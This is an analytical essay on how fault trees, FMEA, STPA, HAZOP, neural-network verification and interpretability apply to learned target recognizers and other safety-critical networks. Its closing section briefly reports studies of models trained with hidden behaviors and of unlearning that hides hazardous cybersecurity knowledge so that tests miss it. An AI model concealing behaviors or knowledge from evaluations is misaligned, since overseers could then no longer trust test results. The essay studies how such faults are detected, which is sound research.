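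Setting the probability to one is honest, but it gives no credit for a good recognizer. Even if the program improved the recognizer until it was almost never wrong, the figure in the tree would still be 1 in 50. To claim a lower figure, the analyst needs a failure rate for the recognizer that will hold in service. The amplifier analyst had such a rate from experience, but a newly trained network has no such history.

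### Scores without a record

FMEA requires a similar estimate in its occurrence column. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, worked through an FMEA for a simple hospital process in which a learned model marks organs or tumors in scans and a physician reviews the result. They listed three causes of a faulty prediction:

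| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

The product of 240 is the highest in their analysis, twice that of human error in reading the scans. It draws attention to the right place, but they arrived at it by judgment, assuming that the model was unreliable because they had no information about its robustness. They still rated occurrence at only 3, because they expected no one to tamper with the scans and thought that ordinary variation would not affect the model much. An engineer working on a weapon can't assume that nobody will tamper with the images.

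Mercolli and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are subjective and warn readers not to reuse theirs. The scores are also hard to reconcile. For the next step of the process, they list a faulty prediction as a cause of misreading the scan and give it 6 for occurrence, although they scored none of the three causes of a faulty prediction above 3.

A component's failure rate depends on where people use it, so measuring the rate would not settle which occurrence score to give it. The recognizer in the snow example is wrong on 1% of desert images but 41% of snow images. On the scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, any failure rate above 5% gets the worst occurrence score. The same weights therefore need different scores in different theaters, and an engineer who fills in the table before the war doesn't know which theater it will be. In an all-desert theater, this recognizer would do better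 than in its test, although Kroll and Berzins write that performance in real use is necessarily lower than in tests. The analyst would still be wrong to use the test figure there.

Mercolli and colleagues rely on the physician to deal with the uncertainty. In their fault tree, an AND gate joins the faulty prediction to the physician's failure to notice it, so good review can make up for a poor model. They would then lower the detection score in a second round of analysis, and a drop from 10 to 2 would reduce the product from 240 to 48 without any change to the model. This is reasonable in a hospital where a physician examines every scan, but it depends on the physician and the model not making the same mistakes.

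### Two recognizers that fail together

Engineers often use an AND gate to justify adding a second component. If two recognizers each miss 1 target in 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same target in 1 case out of 10,000.

Now suppose that 30% of each recognizer's misses have a shared cause, such as a camouflage net that neither has seen before. If p is the chance of a miss and β is the share of misses with a common cause, then

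P(both miss) = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

= 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.007² ≈ 0.00305

This is about 1 in 330, or thirty times the probability the AND gate gives. The squared term contributes almost nothing, so the result depends almost entirely on β, which the analyst doesn't know. Even if β were only 1%, the chance that both miss would be about twice the independent figure.

The relative error in the calculation grows as the recognizers improve. If each misses 1 target in 1,000 and β is still 30%, the true rate at which both miss is 300 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. As long as β stays at 30%, the second recognizer can't catch more than 70% of the targets that the first one misses, however accurate both become.

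At an OR gate, an analyst who assumes independence slightly overestimates the risk when failures share causes. In the Navy's scenario, a single wrong delivery is enough for a catastrophe. If each of the two robots has a 1 in 100 chance of making one, the analyst would calculate a 1.99% chance that at least one of them does. With the same 30% of shared causes, the chance is about 1.70%, because more of the mistakes happen together. The analyst's figure for two wrong deliveries would be far too low.

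The recognizers can fail together even if each error seems to have its own cause. Take two recognizers with the error rates from the snow example, and suppose that their mistakes are independent within each kind of terrain. On the test mixture each is wrong on 3% of images, so multiplying gives 9 joint errors in 10,000. The true figure is

0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.41² ≈ 0.0085

or 85 in 10,000. Snow makes the images harder for both, and most of the joint errors happen there.

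McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT give some idea of how often separately trained models err together. Each copy was wrong on about 16% of the held-out examples, but an average pair disagreed on only 6.9%. Two copies give different labels whenever only one of them is wrong, so that happened on at most 6.9% of examples. Both copies were therefore wrong on at least 12%, compared with about 2.5% if their mistakes had been independent. So at least three-quarters of one copy's mistakes were on examples the other also got wrong.

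So 30% may be far too low for two copies of one design. The BERT copies started from the same pre-trained weights and learned from the same examples, so recognizers with different designs, sensors and training data may share fewer mistakes. Engineers can measure how many they share on test images, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the test.

An enemy can also create shared failures on purpose. Mercolli and colleagues note that an image altered to fool one model often fools others too. An enemy who has never seen either of the weapon's recognizers could develop a decoy against a recognizer of their own, and that decoy might fool both of the weapon's.

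Shared failures also affect the choice of software control category. A function with catastrophic consequences no longer needs the code analysis if it moves into category 3, but that category requires independent safeguards. A second network trained on the same images would be a poor basis for claiming independence, because both networks could fail on the same inputs.

### Listing failures from the function alone

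Safety engineers have a good reply to much of this. They don't need to know the weights to list the ways in which a recognizer can go wrong, because those follow from its job. It can miss a target, report one that isn't there, assign the wrong class or answer too late. They can then trace the effects of each failure through the rest of the system. For the network that looks for the recipient, the table might begin like this:

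| Failure mode | Effect | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed target | Robot walks past the recipient | No delivery |
| False target | Robot takes a statue for the recipient | Package left where anyone can take it |
| Wrong class | Robot takes a bystander for the recipient | Wrong person gets the package |
| Late output | Recipient leaves before the robot arrives | Wrong person gets the package |

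An engineer can fill in these rows before anyone collects training images. The last row shows that a late answer can be as dangerous as a wrong one, so the robots' timing needs its own safeguards. Nagy and Sivapragasam identified timing as a safety function in this way.

The list also covers every kind of bad output, which must be a missing answer, an answer where there should be none, a wrong answer or a late one. If the classes are fixed, the analyst can list every possible confusion between them, which means 90 for ten types of vehicle and 1,560 for 40. The analyst can then rank the confusions by the harm they would do and ask for more tests of the worst, such as mistaking an ambulance for a missile launcher. The ranking supplies the severity column of an FMEA.

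It does not fill in the occurrence column, and the analyst still doesn't know what would set off each failure. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, tried to go further by drawing trees of failure modes for learned systems that advise crews on air and missile defense. In one scenario, a destroyer's system has seen many swarms of drones that only watched the ship. A smaller swarm approaches, the system does not recognize it as a threat, and the drones attack. The team added that an enemy could send harmless swarms first to teach the system that swarms are safe.

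This trigger is specific, and a program could test for it. The team could name it because they had invented the system's past experience along with the scenario. Other entries in the same analysis are much vaguer, such as "Meaningless patterns used for AI/ML". That phrase covers the metal tokens in the X-rays, the grass in the radar images and the shared words in BERT's sentences. An analyst could put it in the tree for any learned component without examining the component.

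Lists of causes have the same weakness. Nagy and Miller combine 31 root causes with at least 15 weapon functions and get at least 465 combinations to assess. Some combinations point to a specific failure, such as a weapon that may fly into the ground because someone labeled a navigation point as 1,500 feet high when it is 1,500 meters high. But "unrepresentative datasets" combined with target recognition could cover thousands of different failures, and to identify them the analyst would need to know which situations the data left out.

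A table with one row per failure mode also does not show how the rows are connected. If the network that identifies the recipient has learned to rely on a bright background, nightfall could make it miss the recipient, choose a bystander, or hesitate so long that the robot arrives late. The table gives these three failures separate occurrence scores, although they share a cause that would affect both robots on the same evening.

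## Does it help to start from accidents instead of parts?

A table of part failures leaves out accidents in which every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one such accident. In a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

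The handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. People and computers have to keep a system within certain limits, and an accident means they failed to, whether or not any part broke.

### The four steps

1. **Losses, hazards and constraints.** Analysts list the losses that nobody will accept, such as deaths or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. A hazard must not mention a part. "Brake failure" is a cause, while "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" is a hazard. Turning a hazard around gives a constraint: the aircraft must keep its distance.
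2. **Control structure.** Analysts draw a diagram of which people and devices give commands, what they control and what information comes back. Each controller has a way of choosing commands and a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each answer becomes another constraint.
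4. **Loss scenarios.** Analysts work out why a controller would give an unsafe command, and why the system might not carry out a safe one.

The first three steps of STPA don't require a list of part failures. Analysts consider broken parts only in the last step, as one kind of cause among several. Leveson and Thomas argue that analysts who name parts at the start easily overlook less obvious causes. Analysts using STPA also consider the worst case without estimating its likelihood, so they don't have to invent the occurrence score that an FMEA requires for a recognizer.

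According to the handbook, in every comparison STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at a lower cost. The method's own developers wrote the handbook, which cites workshop presentations for the details.

### A seeker and a fire-control computer

Suppose a missile has an infrared seeker with a learned recognizer. An operator approves a target before launch. The seeker looks for the target in its images and designates it, and the fire-control computer steers the missile toward whatever the seeker designates and arms the warhead. The operator can call off the attack by radio.

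The losses include dead civilians, dead friendly troops and a failed mission. One hazard is that the missile is on an attack course toward something other than an approved military target. For the command "designate", the third step might produce this table:

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The seeker does not designate an approved launcher that is about to fire on friendly troops |
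| Given | The seeker designates a civilian vehicle |
| Wrong time or order | The seeker designates the launcher too late for the missile to turn |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The seeker keeps designating the launcher after the operator has called off the attack |

The analyst derives the constraint "the seeker must not designate a civilian vehicle" from the second row. As with the failure table for the delivery robot, the analyst can do this without knowing anything about the network.

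The last step can also find problems that an FMEA of the seeker would probably miss. Suppose the seeker switches to the next-best target when smoke hides the first one. The fire-control computer still holds the operator's approval for the first vehicle and applies it to the second. Both devices are doing what their designers intended, as in the Navy accident. The designers can remove the problem by tying each approval to one vehicle at one location.

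### Where the analysis runs out

The analyst must also explain why the seeker would designate a bus in plain view. Leveson and Thomas list four kinds of cause for an unsafe command: a physical failure of the controller, a flawed way of choosing commands, an unsafe command from another controller, and a wrong process model. The last can occur when a controller misinterprets correct information, as when a network receives a sharp image of a bus and classifies it as a launcher. Placing the error in this category does not explain why the network made it.

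In the handbook's example, an automatic brake controller does not brake after landing because it received no touchdown signal, so its process model still has the aircraft in the air. The handbook marks this scenario as unfinished. The finished version adds reasons for the missing signal, such as wheels sliding on a wet runway, a filter that delays the speed reading, a crosswind or a broken sensor. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the loss of a spacecraft in the same way. The lander's legs vibrate as they unfold, the vibration sets off the touchdown signal, and the computer shuts off the thruster in midair.

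Engineers can find causes like these by studying wheels, filters and legs. In the seeker's scenario, the seeker designates a bus because its network classifies the bus as a launcher. The design documents don't explain why the network would make that mistake, and the recognizer's branch of a fault tree stops for the same reason. The analyst can borrow guesses from research on shortcuts, such as bright ground behind the bus or an unfamiliar viewing angle. Some of these may be right, but someone has to test them on the trained network, and the analyst has no way to know when the list is complete.

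Analysts also have difficulty finishing scenarios for ordinary systems. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Such a procedure could show that the seeker's scenario lacks a stated cause, but it could not supply the cause.

The constraint on the seeker has a related weakness, because programmers cannot write it into the network as a line of code. They can only collect more images of buses and retrain the recognizer, which will probably still make some mistakes.

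### Experiments in place of the last step

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The US Army paid for the work. Their example was a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest and uses a single network to turn sensor readings into actions. They could not draw a control structure inside the network, so they divided the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then listed unsafe actions and looked for loss scenarios by flying the trained drone under disturbances "rather than analyzing the control structure."

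In the obstacle-avoidance runs, the drone got past a single tree every time in still air and in a light breeze of 2.25 meters per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 meters per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it was 90%. An analyst could have guessed that wind would cause trouble, but not that a wind of 9 meters per second would make the drone fail nearly half the time.

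The analysis also found that even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 meters, a hazard that the success rate did not reflect. Senczyszyn and colleagues had listed this hazard at the start, but they still concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 meters per second. The evidence for that is thin, because they flew 20 runs in still air, and a drone that fails 14% of the time would still complete 20 runs in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

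They attributed most of the failures to avoidance maneuvers that were too weak or too strong. This identifies the unsafe action but not why the network produced it, and they acknowledge finding only statistical links between conditions and failures. They then trained the network for another 3 million steps at each wind level, with a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but did not report how well the retrained drone flew. Engineers would also have to repeat the experiments on the retrained network, and the experiments can reveal weaknesses only to disturbances that someone thought to include, such as wind, fog, sensor noise and delays.

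### Guide words for a network

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022), an earlier project, applied hazard analysis inside the network. It started from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A HAZOP team goes through a plant and combines guide words such as "no", "less" and "more" with each flow. For "less" and "coolant", the team asks what would happen if too little coolant arrived.

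The new method, called HILLS, does this at three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned component, and the inside of the network. The researchers, partly funded by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, tried it on an underwater vehicle that finds a dock by camera and docks itself. They added guide words such as "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered. Some of their entries, slightly shortened, were:

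| Level | Deviation | Result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | No action | Erratic path | No data from the sensor | Acoustic guidance |
| Development | Wrong label | Low accuracy | People label images wrongly | Check the labels |
| Inside the network | Wrong feature extraction | Wrong outputs | Wrong training settings | Use explanation methods to locate the fault |

The entry for the whole system gives engineers something to build: acoustic guidance, which still works when the camera fails. The entry for development is less specific but useful, because someone can check the labels. Another remedy for bad labels is to keep the classifier's reliability on critical objects above "X", which restates the goal and leaves the number blank. The entry for the inside of the network would apply to any network, and its remedy is to examine the network after training. None of the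 paper's examples includes a cue that this network had learned, such as a light or a color near the dock.

HAZOP assumes that problems come from departures from the design intent. "Less coolant" is a useful phrase because an engineer has decided how much coolant should flow. Nobody decides what a particular layer of a network should extract from an image, so a team can recognize "wrong feature extraction" only by its results.

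### Hazards in the training data

Hazard analysis works better on the preparation of training data, because people choose the steps and can describe them. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product. They analyzed how developers prepare the training data and combine the generator with filters, and how artists use the product. They left out the generator's architecture because they found it hard to divide into components or draw as a control structure.

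In interviews that Rismani and colleagues held with 30 industry practitioners in 2022, participants expected the same difficulty. One said that the functions of a large model are spread through it, so "the boundaries are not there anymore". These were first impressions from people who had no expertise in safety engineering and had heard about each method for around five minutes. The interviews also left too little time for useful comments on loss scenarios, the step where the learned component causes the most trouble.

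The 2023 analysis of data preparation covered six filters, which removed material such as sensitive records, adult content and text in other languages. FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. For example, the language filter might delete new English words, or words that only some social groups use, which would affect what the generator could draw. STPA also identified problems between teams, such as one team delivering its filtering requirements too late for another to act on them. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours. Rismani and colleagues presented the results as illustrations and checked them against published literature, not failures of a real product.

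A weapons program could analyze its own data in this way. Suppose the developers discard blurred images to improve quality. An analyst who asks what else this step removes might realize that it removes images of fast-moving vehicles and vehicles behind dust. Analysts can find such gaps before training, but they can't tell from the data preparation alone what the network will do with a vehicle that the data left out.

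Rismani, Dobbe and Moon later applied STPA to a learned insulin controller, an image generator and a system that warns of infection in premature babies (*From Silos to Systems*, 2024). They drew the boundaries of their analysis around development and use instead of around the model, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns.

Two of their findings also apply to weapons. First, retraining, updates or wider use can change a system faster than its safeguards adapt. Conventional STPA does not usually cover this source of losses. Second, a component's role can change while its software stays the same. If a hospital requires doctors to follow the infection warning, the warning system in effect gives commands, though its designers meant it to advise. The same would happen with the seeker if commanders expected operators to approve whatever it proposed.

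### Constraints on the whole weapon

Supporters of STPA can reply that engineers need to make sure the network can't kill anyone by mistaking a bus for a launcher, but don't need to know why it makes that mistake. This follows from the handbook, where Leveson and Thomas shift the emphasis from preventing failures to enforcing constraints on the system's behavior.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, apply this principle to learned components by treating the model as an unreliable part and designing controls around it. Their example was an app that recommends hiking trails. Using GPT-4o, an older language model, for much of the work, they listed 145 losses for 20 groups of people and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

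A long list of hazards is not necessarily a good one. The handbook recommends no more than about seven to ten, and one of the 50 was the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing remedy, not a dangerous condition. But Hong and colleagues found a real weakness when they analyzed their own proposed controls. They had planned a dashboard for monitoring the app without making sure that anyone would check it regularly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) likewise analyzed the safeguards around an advanced AI model instead of its internal workings, and found causes of loss that a less structured analysis might miss. Newer language models could probably do more of this work, but a model that has only the design documents lacks the same information that a human analyst with only those documents lacks.

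For the missile, engineers could add the constraint that the fire-control computer must not arm the warhead outside an area the operator has confirmed to be free of civilians. The computer can enforce this with a map and the missile's position, so the warhead stays unarmed if the seeker designates a bus outside the area. The constraint doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it remains in force after retraining, and engineers can test it in the ordinary way.

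This answer is strong while the area stays clear. If a bus drives in after the operator has checked, something has to recognize it. That could be the operator watching the seeker's video or a second recognizer, and either might make the same mistake as the seeker.

Constraints can also keep the missile from reaching many real targets. Engineers who don't know when the network makes mistakes have to plan for the worst case in all conditions, so they may make the permitted area too small. If they knew that the network confuses buses with launchers only in snow, they could restrict the missile in snow and allow it a larger area in other weather.

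## Can failure modes be found by examining the trained network?

The missile's engineers can't learn from the design documents that its recognizer confuses buses with launchers only in snow. But the trained weights determine the network's answer to every possible image, so in principle the engineers could find the confusion by examining them. Researchers in formal verification try to prove mathematically what a trained network can and cannot output, while those in interpretability try to work out what its internal parts respond to and how they combine.

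### How a verifier proves a property

To verify a network, engineers first write a property, which consists of a region of inputs and an output that the network must not produce for any input in that region. A verifier then searches the region for a counterexample, an input that produces the forbidden output. If the verifier can show that there is none, it has proved the property for every input in the region, including those nobody tested.

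Consider a tiny network that takes a number x between −1 and 1 and computes

output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. Each ReLU produces a value between 0 and 1, so the output can't exceed 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the property. The verifier therefore splits the region at zero. If x is positive, the second ReLU produces 0 and the output is x. If x is negative, the first produces 0 and the output is −x. The output can't exceed 1 in either half, which proves the property.

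This also works for larger networks. Once the verifier assumes which ReLUs pass their input on and which produce zero, the rest of the calculation is linear, and standard methods can solve it. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU, so a network with 300 ReLUs could require checking about 2 × 10^90 cases.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is always fast. Like the hardness result for predicting training, this concerns the worst case, and a verifier can often skip most of the splits.

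### Proofs about collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because of concern that the table was too large for certified aircraft computers, they trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to replace it.

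Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. Some of the results were:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With another aircraft directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
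| With a distant and much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples in 35 |
| With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | No answer in time for the one network checked |
| With a large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the advisory is "clear of conflict" or another weak left | Counterexample in the one network checked |

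The last counterexample was a real failure. The network's advice differed from the lookup table's, simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. But the 35 networks with counterexamples were behaving acceptably. They had a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory, so they could recommend a turn even when the other aircraft was far away. People had to decide whether the counterexamples the verifier found were failures.

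For weapons with similar inputs, safety engineers want this kind of evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If a proof covers a dangerous condition completely, engineers can close that branch of the fault tree, for the network weights that were checked, without estimating a failure rate. They can write the condition down because distances, angles and speeds have a meaning outside the network.

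### What current verifiers can handle

The 41 proofs in the second row of the table took more than four days of computing. Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, each with a limit of 116 seconds per ACAS Xu question.

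The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two people built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, so writing a good verifier no longer requires years of work. The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights.

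The people who propose the benchmarks choose the questions, so the 94% does not estimate how much a verifier could prove about an arbitrary recognizer. For one benchmark, the proposer trained classifiers of small photographs specially to make proofs easier. When one design had to withstand changes to every pixel value of up to 2/255 of its range, its accuracy was 83.5%, and α,β-CROWN could guarantee the right answer for 66.0% of test images. When the same design had to withstand changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy was 57.2% and the guaranteed share was 35.5%. A contractor who trains for stronger proofs may therefore deliver a less accurate classifier.

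Verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. Rounding is one source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on a computer that rounds. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were incorrect. The competition's organizers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Until then, anyone who relies on a verifier in a safety case also has to justify trusting the verifier.

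### Nobody can write "is a tank" in pixels

Because a target recognizer's inputs are pixels, stating the property to be proved is much harder than proving it. The usual substitute is local robustness, which Le and Cao measured. A recognizer is locally robust on a given image if no change of at most ε per pixel alters its output.

The recognizer with two cues shows how little this can reveal. A tank in the desert has a = 1 for its hull and b = 1 for its background. If both numbers can move by up to ε, the lowest possible score with weights (0.2, 0.8) is

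0.2(1 − ε) + 0.8(1 − ε) = 1 − ε

With weights (0.8, 0.2), the lowest score is also 1 − ε. A verifier would therefore certify both recognizers for any ε below 1, although the first is wrong about every tank on a road.

A better property would require the score to stay above zero whenever a = 1, for every b between −1 and 1. The lowest score is 0.6 for the recognizer that relies on the hull and −0.6 for the one that relies on the background, so the verifier would find the failure. But engineers can write this property only because one input means "hull of a tank". When the inputs are pixels, they can't state which combinations of values show a tank. If they could, they would have a rule for recognizing tanks and would not need to train a network.

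The competition's image benchmarks test inputs close to known pictures. One involves recognizing indoor objects while the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimeter. Another uses traffic signs, and one of its networks classifies 96.5% of German signs correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese signs from the classes they share with the German signs. The properties to be proved cover small changes to pictures of German signs, so proving all of them would not reveal the lower accuracy on Belgian and Chinese signs.

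Some researchers verify a recognizer together with an image generator, so that they don't have to describe the inputs as pixels. In one benchmark, a generator turns five numbers into a camera image of a vehicle on the road ahead. One number sets the distance to the vehicle, and the other four control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator.

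A weapons program could do the same with a generator of tank images, using heading, range and background as inputs. But the proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce, so if it can't produce a tank on a snowy road, the verifier can't find a failure there. If the generator was trained on data, the original problem returns, because engineers would have to show that its tanks look like real ones to the sensor.

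Today, a proof about a recognizer can support a narrow claim, such as that sensor noise below a certain level won't change its answers on a given set of images. The claim applies only to one set of weights, and Le and Cao's digit networks differed greatly in how much a verifier could prove about them. Faster verifiers would help less than a sensor simulator that engineers had checked thoroughly against real images, because the simulator would let them specify the properties to be proved in terms of tanks instead of pixels.

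### Reading a model's rule before testing it

Interpretability researchers can look for signs of which rule a model has learned and predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs, without needing a written property. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such predictions come true.

The researchers trained 270 small networks, built like language models, to label sequences of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a sequence is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Under the nesting rule, each closing parenthesis must also match an earlier opening one. The sequence "(())" is true under both rules, and "()))" is false under both. The researchers held back sequences such as "())(", which only the counting rule accepts, for the final test.

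The researchers varied the networks' number of layers (one, two or three), their width, and weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights. They trained each of the 18 combinations with five sets of starting weights and three data orders. All 270 networks scored at least 99% on familiar data.

On the test sequences, 66 networks always followed the counting rule, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 unexpectedly answered "true" whenever the first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They can't have used this rule on familiar data, where it would have mislabeled many sequences. The researchers suspect that it was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar sequences. If so, a suppressed shortcut can return after deployment without having affected any ordinary test.

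Changing only the starting weights or only the data order often moved accuracy on the test sequences by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90.

To predict the rule, the researchers examined attention heads, the parts of a network that set how much weight each position in a sequence gets. They used only familiar sequences to look for heads whose weights separated the positions where closing parentheses so far outnumbered opening ones from all the others. In "()))", those are the third and fourth positions. A network that tracks this has the information it needs to apply the nesting rule.

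Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head later followed the nesting rule on most test sequences, but only 68% of the networks that followed the rule had one. Finding the head was therefore good evidence that a network would follow the rule, but its absence was only weak evidence that the network would not.

The researchers also trained 79 larger networks to turn English statements into questions. The grammatical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb would instead start with "Doesn't". Of the networks with a certain kind of head, 76% followed the grammatical rule, and 85% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks followed the rule, so assuming that all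 of them did would have been right 67% of the time, only nine percentage points below the head's 76%.

### When the design predicts better than the weights

The researchers then compared predictions based on the internals of the parentheses networks with predictions based on three design choices: depth, width and weight decay. They measured how often each method ranked a network that followed the nesting rule above one that did not. Guessing would score 0.50.

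| Basis of prediction | New networks, familiar design settings | New design settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

So an engineer who knew only these design choices would have made the best predictions, but only if someone had already trained and tested other networks with the same settings. For an untried combination of settings, knowing the design was nearly useless for prediction, but looking inside the network still helped.

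Design documents can predict how a network will fail when there is a record of how similar networks failed, which counts against the claim that failure modes can never be derived from a design. A relay's design is informative for the same reason. But a new weapon often combines a new network, a new sensor and new data, and nobody has a record of how that combination fails.

A part of a network can reliably predict a behavior without causing it. When Li and colleagues forced all the heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of tracking head got worse at the nesting rule, but networks with another type got better. The presence of the second type had predicted that a network would follow the rule, even though those heads made it follow the rule less well. Accuracy on familiar data fell by only 0.6% on average in this experiment. An engineer who disabled a suspicious part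 of a recognizer and repeated the ordinary tests could therefore miss a large change in how it handles unfamiliar images.

The method also required two known rules and hundreds of trained networks. To copy it, a weapons program would train many recognizers, test each on pictures of tanks on roads, and look for an internal sign that separates those that pass from those that fail. But a program with those pictures can test its recognizer on them directly. The sign would be useful if it also worked for later designs, and the scores of 0.73 and 0.75 are modest evidence that it might.

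### Are individual neurons understandable?

Finding a failure that nobody suspects requires a more general way to interpret a network. A natural starting point is the neuron, a unit that combines its inputs into a single number. For years most researchers considered neurons a poor guide because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

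*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this view is largely mistaken. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. Preliminary checks on the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job.

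The essay's results for image classifiers are closer to target recognition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early classifier, were easy to interpret. Changing the architecture while keeping the same size and training data made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. If target recognizers behave the same way, engineers might be able to see from the neurons which vehicles a small network groups together.

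*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in another language model. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

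In one example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" when the text is about either John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the Gospel writer. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John. An analyst who relied on such descriptions could know what activates a neuron in a vehicle-recognition network without knowing which vehicle the neuron makes the network report.

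There may also be too many neurons to read, even if each one can be understood. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token (a word or part of a word) in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need 33 days without breaks to read that many. AI agents can do much of this reading, and a target recognizer may be far smaller, so the number alone doesn't rule out examining the network.

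### Failures found from the inside

The best evidence that inspection can find unknown faults comes from tests on models with deliberately planted faults. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviors. Their methods, which compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, helped an auditor find the behaviors from the weights. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the forgetting methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A knowledge test would not have shown the difference, because a model can score low in either case.

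A weapons program could try this if it adapts a recognizer from a general image network and keeps the original for comparison. But a hidden behavior that someone deliberately trained into the network may leave clearer traces than a shortcut that was there from the start.

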